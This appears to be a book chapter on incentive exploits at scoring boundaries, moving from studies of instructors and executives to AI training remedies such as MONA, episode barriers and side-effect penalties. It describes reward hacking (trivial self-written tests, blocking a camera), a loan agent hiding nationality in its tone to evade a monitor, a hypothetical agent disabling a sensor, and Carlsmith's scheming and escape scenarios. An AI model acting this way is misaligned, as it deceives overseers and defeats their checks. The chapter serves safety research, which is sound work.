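The US Air Force Academy assigns students at random to instructors in required courses, and students can't avoid the later courses by changing subject. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used its records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They concentrated on introductory calculus, in which all students took the same exams. Instructors shared the grading, with one marking the first question for every student, another marking the second, and so on, so a lenient instructor could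 not give their own students an advantage.

For each instructor, the researchers estimated how much better students did than their backgrounds predicted, first in calculus and then in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. They also compared both estimates with students' ratings of the instructor. These are the correlations between the resulting rankings:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
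|---|---|
| Calculus results and later results | −0.68 |
| Calculus results and student ratings | 0.36 |
| Later results and student ratings | −0.31 |

The instructor who ranked last for later results was seventh for calculus results and sixth for student ratings. Less experienced instructors without a doctorate tended to produce better calculus grades than senior instructors, but worse results afterwards.

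The figure of −0.68 probably overstates the conflict. It compares rankings of individual estimates, which are uncertain. Carrell and West's statistical model also estimates the underlying variation between instructors, and those figures imply a correlation of

$$\frac{-0.0004}{\sqrt{0.0028 \times 0.0025}} \approx -0.15$$

This is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that an instructor's effect on current grades is a weak predictor of their effect on later ones. The effects are also modest. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by about 0.6% of the points available.

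Carrell and West's study does not show that instructors were exploiting the exam, and they say they can only speculate about the cause. All the instructors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it, but a newer instructor might instead follow the syllabus closely out of inexperience. Either way, a school deciding whom to promote cannot use current grades or student ratings to identify the instructors whose students do well later.

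### Executives who are about to leave or sell

A chief executive who will soon retire may gain little from research that pays off in ten years. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan studied this problem at firms with large research programmes in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991). Executives tended to spend less on research in their final years in office, and the cuts were smaller when they owned more of the firm's stock. But retirement may coincide with other changes that affect research spending, such as a new strategy or an ageing product line.

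Pay schedules provide a cleaner test. Firms often give executives shares and options that they can't sell until a set date, called the vesting date. Boards usually choose that date several years ahead, so it is unlikely to depend on business conditions in the quarter when it falls. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compared firms' investment in quarters when their chief executives had more equity vesting with quarters when they had less.

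Executives sold more equity in quarters when more of it vested. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 more in equity sales that quarter, 16% above average. It was also associated with slower growth in spending on research and equipment. The annualised slowdown was 0.2% of the firm's assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

The firms were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and executives tended to sell shares shortly after the good news. Related work by Edmans and other co-authors found that executives moved news into the months when their equity vested and away from the months just before and after.

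It is less certain that the missing investment would have been worthwhile. Some executives invest too much, and a vesting date might encourage them to cut waste. A general drive for efficiency seems unlikely, though, because Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales growth at the same time. Boards might also schedule vesting for quarters in which they expect few good projects, but the result held for awards made at least two years earlier, and few boards can forecast a single quarter that far ahead. Both checks are indirect, and Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is easier to show that pay caused an action than to show that the action reduced the firm's long-term value.

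### Later vesting and clawback

If vesting encourages executives to cut investment, delaying vesting should reduce those cuts. Comparing firms with long and short vesting periods can't test this, because firms with many long-term projects tend to choose longer periods. Edmans and colleagues describe two studies that avoid the problem.

Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner studied a change in accounting rules that led some firms to bring vesting dates forward, and found that investment then fell. Behaviour again changed when the boundary moved, and the boundary moved because of a reporting rule rather than a shortage of good projects.

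The second study, by Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal, tested a longer window by examining votes on shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Firms where such a proposal barely passes are probably much like firms where it barely fails, so any later difference between them is likely due to the proposal. The firms that adopted long-term pay performed better in the long run. However, this comparison measures the effect only for firms whose shareholders were evenly divided. Firms where nearly all shareholders wanted or opposed the change may respond differently.

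Clawback is harder to assess, because the best experiment on it concerned missed targets rather than late harm. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a trial at 294 car dealerships. Some dealerships received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets, while the others received the same bonuses afterwards. Behavioural economists had predicted that people would work harder to avoid a loss than to earn a gain.

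Paying dealerships in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5% and revenue by $45 million over four months. Pierce attributes part of this to stronger incentives for gaming. A dealership that stands to lose money it already has may focus on meeting the target, even if it loses other sales. A clawback for loans that default years later might work differently because it would add information about the outcome, whereas the dealership trial changed only the timing of payment.

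### From people to trained policies

The officials and salespeople in these studies knew the date and could choose when to act. A procurement officer understands without practice that a budget expires at midnight on 30 September, but a simple reinforcement learner has to try a rewarded action by chance before training can reinforce it. Language models are more like the officials, because they can read a deadline in a prompt and work out how to use it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it planned its coffee swaps.

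The calculus instructors are closer to a policy that training has selected. Suppose the academy kept only the instructors whose students got the best calculus grades, and hired others like them. Average calculus grades would rise, but results in later courses would probably stay about the same or fall slightly, even if no instructor changed their teaching to get a better score. Training can repeat this selection over thousands of episodes, so it can amplify an advantage too small for any one person to notice.

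People's careers also extend beyond a single deadline. Edmans and colleagues found that the link between vesting and investment was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have longer to suffer from a firm's decline. Later outcomes don't affect a policy's training unless the designers include them in the reward. But career concerns can also increase the pressure to meet a target, as they did for hospital managers who feared losing their jobs.

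Some of these remedies carry over to trained agents better than others. Letting agencies keep unspent money works only if they trust Congress not to take it back, whereas a trainer can reward an agent directly for unspent budget. The dealerships' response to prepaid bonuses probably depended on how people feel about losses. For a basic learner that doesn't discount future rewards, receiving 10 points at the start and losing them at the end gives the same return as never receiving them, so prepaying the bonus should not change which policy is best.

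Gruber and colleagues had to estimate what hospitals would have done without a four-hour limit, but a developer can run an agent's tasks with and without a time limit and compare the results. If the agent finishes sooner with the limit and its work is just as good, a spike in completions just before the limit is not a reason to remove it.

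## Longer horizons and shorter horizons as opposing remedies

Several remedies for boundary exploits make an agent's score depend on later events. Trainers can wait for outcomes, bootstrap at a time limit or subtract a closing reserve. These methods remove the gain from delaying bad consequences until after scoring ends, but they also reward plans that take many steps to produce results. Some alignment researchers want to avoid training agents to make such plans.

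Suppose an agent runs a machine for ten days. Skipping maintenance on day 10 saves 3 points, but the machine then breaks down on day 30, which loses 10 points. Skipping therefore gains 3 points if scoring stops on day 10 but loses 7 if scoring continues to day 40. But the later score may rely on a sensor that reports breakdowns. If the agent can give up 1 point to disable the sensor, skipping maintenance and disabling the sensor gains 2 points, while doing the maintenance gains nothing. The longer window then gives the agent a reason to disable the sensor that it didn't have under the shorter one.

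Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives another reason to prefer short horizons. Training on shorter tasks might lower the risk that a model performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith personally estimates a 25% chance of this in a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. Carlsmith adds that even a model that wants only the current episode's reward might fake good behaviour or try to escape human control to get it, especially if the episode is long.

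### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to look only one step ahead and leaving the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

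where *V*(*s′*) is the future reward the agent can expect from the next state. MONA replaces that term with the overseer's approval, *A*:

$$r(s,a) + A(s,a)$$

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to.

The approval serves as a terminal value at every step. Without it, a one-step agent would treat every step as its last. In the Last Moment problem, where jumping into a trap earns 1 point and each further step in it loses 1, the agent would jump immediately. Any approval below −1 for the jump keeps it out of the trap, however much time remains.

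A bootstrapped value also accounts for future outcomes, but training fits it to the rewards that follow the agent's own actions. If disabling a sensor leads to higher rewards, the estimated value of disabling it rises, whereas the overseer's approval rises only if the overseer thinks disabling it is a good idea. MONA can therefore discourage the trick even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

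This protection covers only exploits that need more than one step. The agent can still gain from a single action that looks better to the overseer than it is. For example, training a chatbot on ratings of single answers is already close to MONA, and it can still teach the chatbot to flatter users.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps.

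In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but its code did worse on separate tests that the agent had not written.

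The second setting was a loan decision. The model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

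$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The MONA agent scored about that much, while the ordinary agent scored more. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never found any, but the ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

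The penalty probably didn't cause this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is closest to a boundary exploit because the agent can change when the episode ends. On a small grid, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, whereas pushing in one box as intended earns less than 1.

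*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For agents trained with MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath didn't retrain the agents for this comparison, so it confirms what the original data contain but is not an independent replication.

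Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training rewards, as well as which behaviour the agent tries. But the approval in these runs came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is much more help than a real overseer could give.

### What the overseer has to foresee

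An overseer cannot approve of a good plan that it doesn't understand. AlphaGo, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught it that move. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is a perfect forecast, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly values each action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. With real overseers, they expect agents trained with MONA to earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because monitoring could probably still catch reward hacking.

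A compromise is to let the agent look several steps ahead before the approval takes over. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent finish the task when the approval was noisy, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the exploit appeared. In practice, designers won't know how many steps the easiest exploit takes, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

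Lengthening a horizon slightly can also make results worse. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The first path has the higher total after one step, the second after two, and the first again after three. A trainer who extends a window therefore needs to extend it far enough to include the late effects that matter most.

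Heath tested a more realistic source of approval for Camera Dropbox, using simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the exploit. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, with 1,536 training steps against about a million in the original experiment, and mostly one run per setting. An agent that usually fails has few chances to use the exploit, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

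The exploit can also return if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to influence the copy.

Showing an overseer the outcome helps when the outcome reveals the fault, but can do harm when the fault produced a good outcome. Simulated outcomes worked in training shopping assistants, whose main fault was making false claims about products, which the outcomes exposed. In the loan setting, the hidden message produced the good outcome, so the outcome rewarded it.

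### Reward that ends when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses the end of an episode as a safety barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with an operator, who also gives the rewards. It maximises only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and the remaining steps earn nothing. By the time the agent could affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are already fixed, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

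The agent also has to believe this. It learns a model of the world from experience, and more than one model may fit. In one model, its reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. Both make the same predictions if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an agent that uses the second model might try to trick the operator into having the number changed once the operator has left the room.

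The design favours the first kind of model by penalising models that need more memory to predict rewards within an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that tracking the outside world takes extra memory. They prove that, under this assumption, a severe enough penalty makes the agent very likely to settle on a harmless model eventually. The proof does not cover early episodes, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

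The barrier also removes any reason to avoid harm outside the room. If the operator asks for a maintenance plan, the agent does best by offering a convincing one, and a bad plan may not fail until weeks after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of deception correctable. Once a plan has failed, better-informed operators can go back in and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal, but this works only if they can recover from the first failure.

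### When training counts more than one episode

Both designs rely on training to ignore rewards beyond the boundary the designer has chosen. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode, over which training applies pressure, must not be longer than the intuitive one. It was longer in some of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, in which an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. These were the rewards:

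| Last round | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should have defected every time. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues found that training can still favour cooperation when an outer process works on a longer timescale, such as one that periodically copies the most successful learners. When they replaced the copying with a second learning algorithm that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one.

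The second needs no outer process. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled at 80% to 90% cooperation in three of five runs, even with a discount factor of zero. The learner usually repeated its last action, so its estimates came mostly from the rewards of −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. This hid the immediate advantage of defecting. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

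The proposed remedy rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so the next learner gets the benefit of cooperation and the cooperator looks worse by comparison. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

In the simulated news service, where rotation failed, the researchers selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted users' clicks. Selection made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, which can make clicks easier to predict. It had this effect only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on a weak learner could miss an incentive that a stronger one would follow.

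### Credit for leaving future tasks possible

Another approach keeps the task's own reward short-sighted but charges the agent for lasting damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that an unknown second task will start from wherever the agent leaves things. If the agent can predict the effects of its actions exactly, its credit at the end of the first task is

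$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from the final state *s*, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, each takes five steps, and γ is 0.9. The credit is then 0.59β. If the agent breaks a vase that one of the tasks needs, the credit falls to 0.295β.

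The credit is a terminal value that doesn't require the designer to list every kind of damage. But it can encourage the agent to interfere with other people. In one test, a sushi dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a customer. No future task could use the dish once the customer ate it, so the agent took it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the final state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. With this baseline, the agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would otherwise have become impossible.

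The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode in small grid worlds. In the vase and box tests, an agent that took the shortest route broke a vase or trapped a box in a corner. The coin puzzle had two boxes that the agent could leave stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
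| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The reward for being able to return failed in the last two tests because the tasks required irreversible steps. The agent lost that reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to avoid further damage. On a larger puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the neural network left about one side effect per episode.

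Delayed damage is harder to measure against a baseline. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building, and the designer compares the result of each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step. When the vase lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent receives no penalty. Designers can simulate what will happen after each action if the agent then stops, but *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the simulation needs to run long enough to include the delayed effects. The agent receives no penalty for damage that occurs after the simulation ends.

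Even a long enough simulation can penalise the wrong step. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

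Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode solves this problem, because the vase would have stayed intact. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match that outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of environments for studying side effects, adds that this baseline requires a full simulation and, in its single-state form, doesn't work in chaotic environments.

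### The same choice under each remedy

None of these studies compared the remedies on one task, but the machine example shows how they differ. Suppose the breakdown results from wear that the agent caused, and the machine would have kept working if the agent had left it idle. The table gives the agent's score relative to doing the maintenance:

| Remedy | Skip maintenance | Skip it and disable the sensor |
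|---|---|---|
| None: score to day 10 | +3 | +2 |
| Score to day 40 | −7 | +2 |
| MONA, with an overseer who expects a breakdown | −7 | −8 |
| MONA, with an overseer who sees a 20% chance of one | +1 | 0 |
| Credit of 10 points for leaving the machine usable after day 30 | −7 | −8 |

Scoring up to day 40 doesn't require anyone to predict the breakdown, but the overseer has to wait for it, trace it to the missed maintenance, and know whether the sensor still works.

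MONA depends on a forecast by the overseer instead. The overseer's approval of skipping must be below −3, so the overseer has to put the chance of a breakdown above 30%. The overseer doesn't need to anticipate the sensor trick, because disabling the sensor loses 1 point and earns no approval.

Giving an agent credit for future tasks requires a model of how the machine wears out and a reasonable guess about what people will want to do with it. If the model covers only tasks that finish by day 20, the agent loses no credit by skipping maintenance, because the machine is still working then. The agent also gets no credit for saving a machine that would have failed on day 30 in the baseline case, where the agent leaves it idle. Side-effect penalties are therefore better suited to damage the agent causes than to problems it neglects.

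Rotating learners between environments would make this problem worse. If another learner takes over the machine on day 11, the first one keeps the 3 points and the breakdown happens during the second one's turn. Rotation removes the incentive to invest in later episodes, whether by manipulating users or by maintaining a machine.

Trainers may be able to combine long and short horizons by using late outcomes to improve the overseer's forecasts rather than to reward the agent directly. For example, records of other machines that missed maintenance could teach the overseer how often such machines break down. But if the records include machines whose sensors the agent disabled, the overseer may learn that disabling a sensor prevents breakdowns and start approving it.

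A longer window is the simpler choice when the late outcome is quick to observe and hard to fake, as when a speed benchmark waits for a program to finish all its work. MONA is more useful when an agent can tamper with the later measurement and the overseer can still judge each step.
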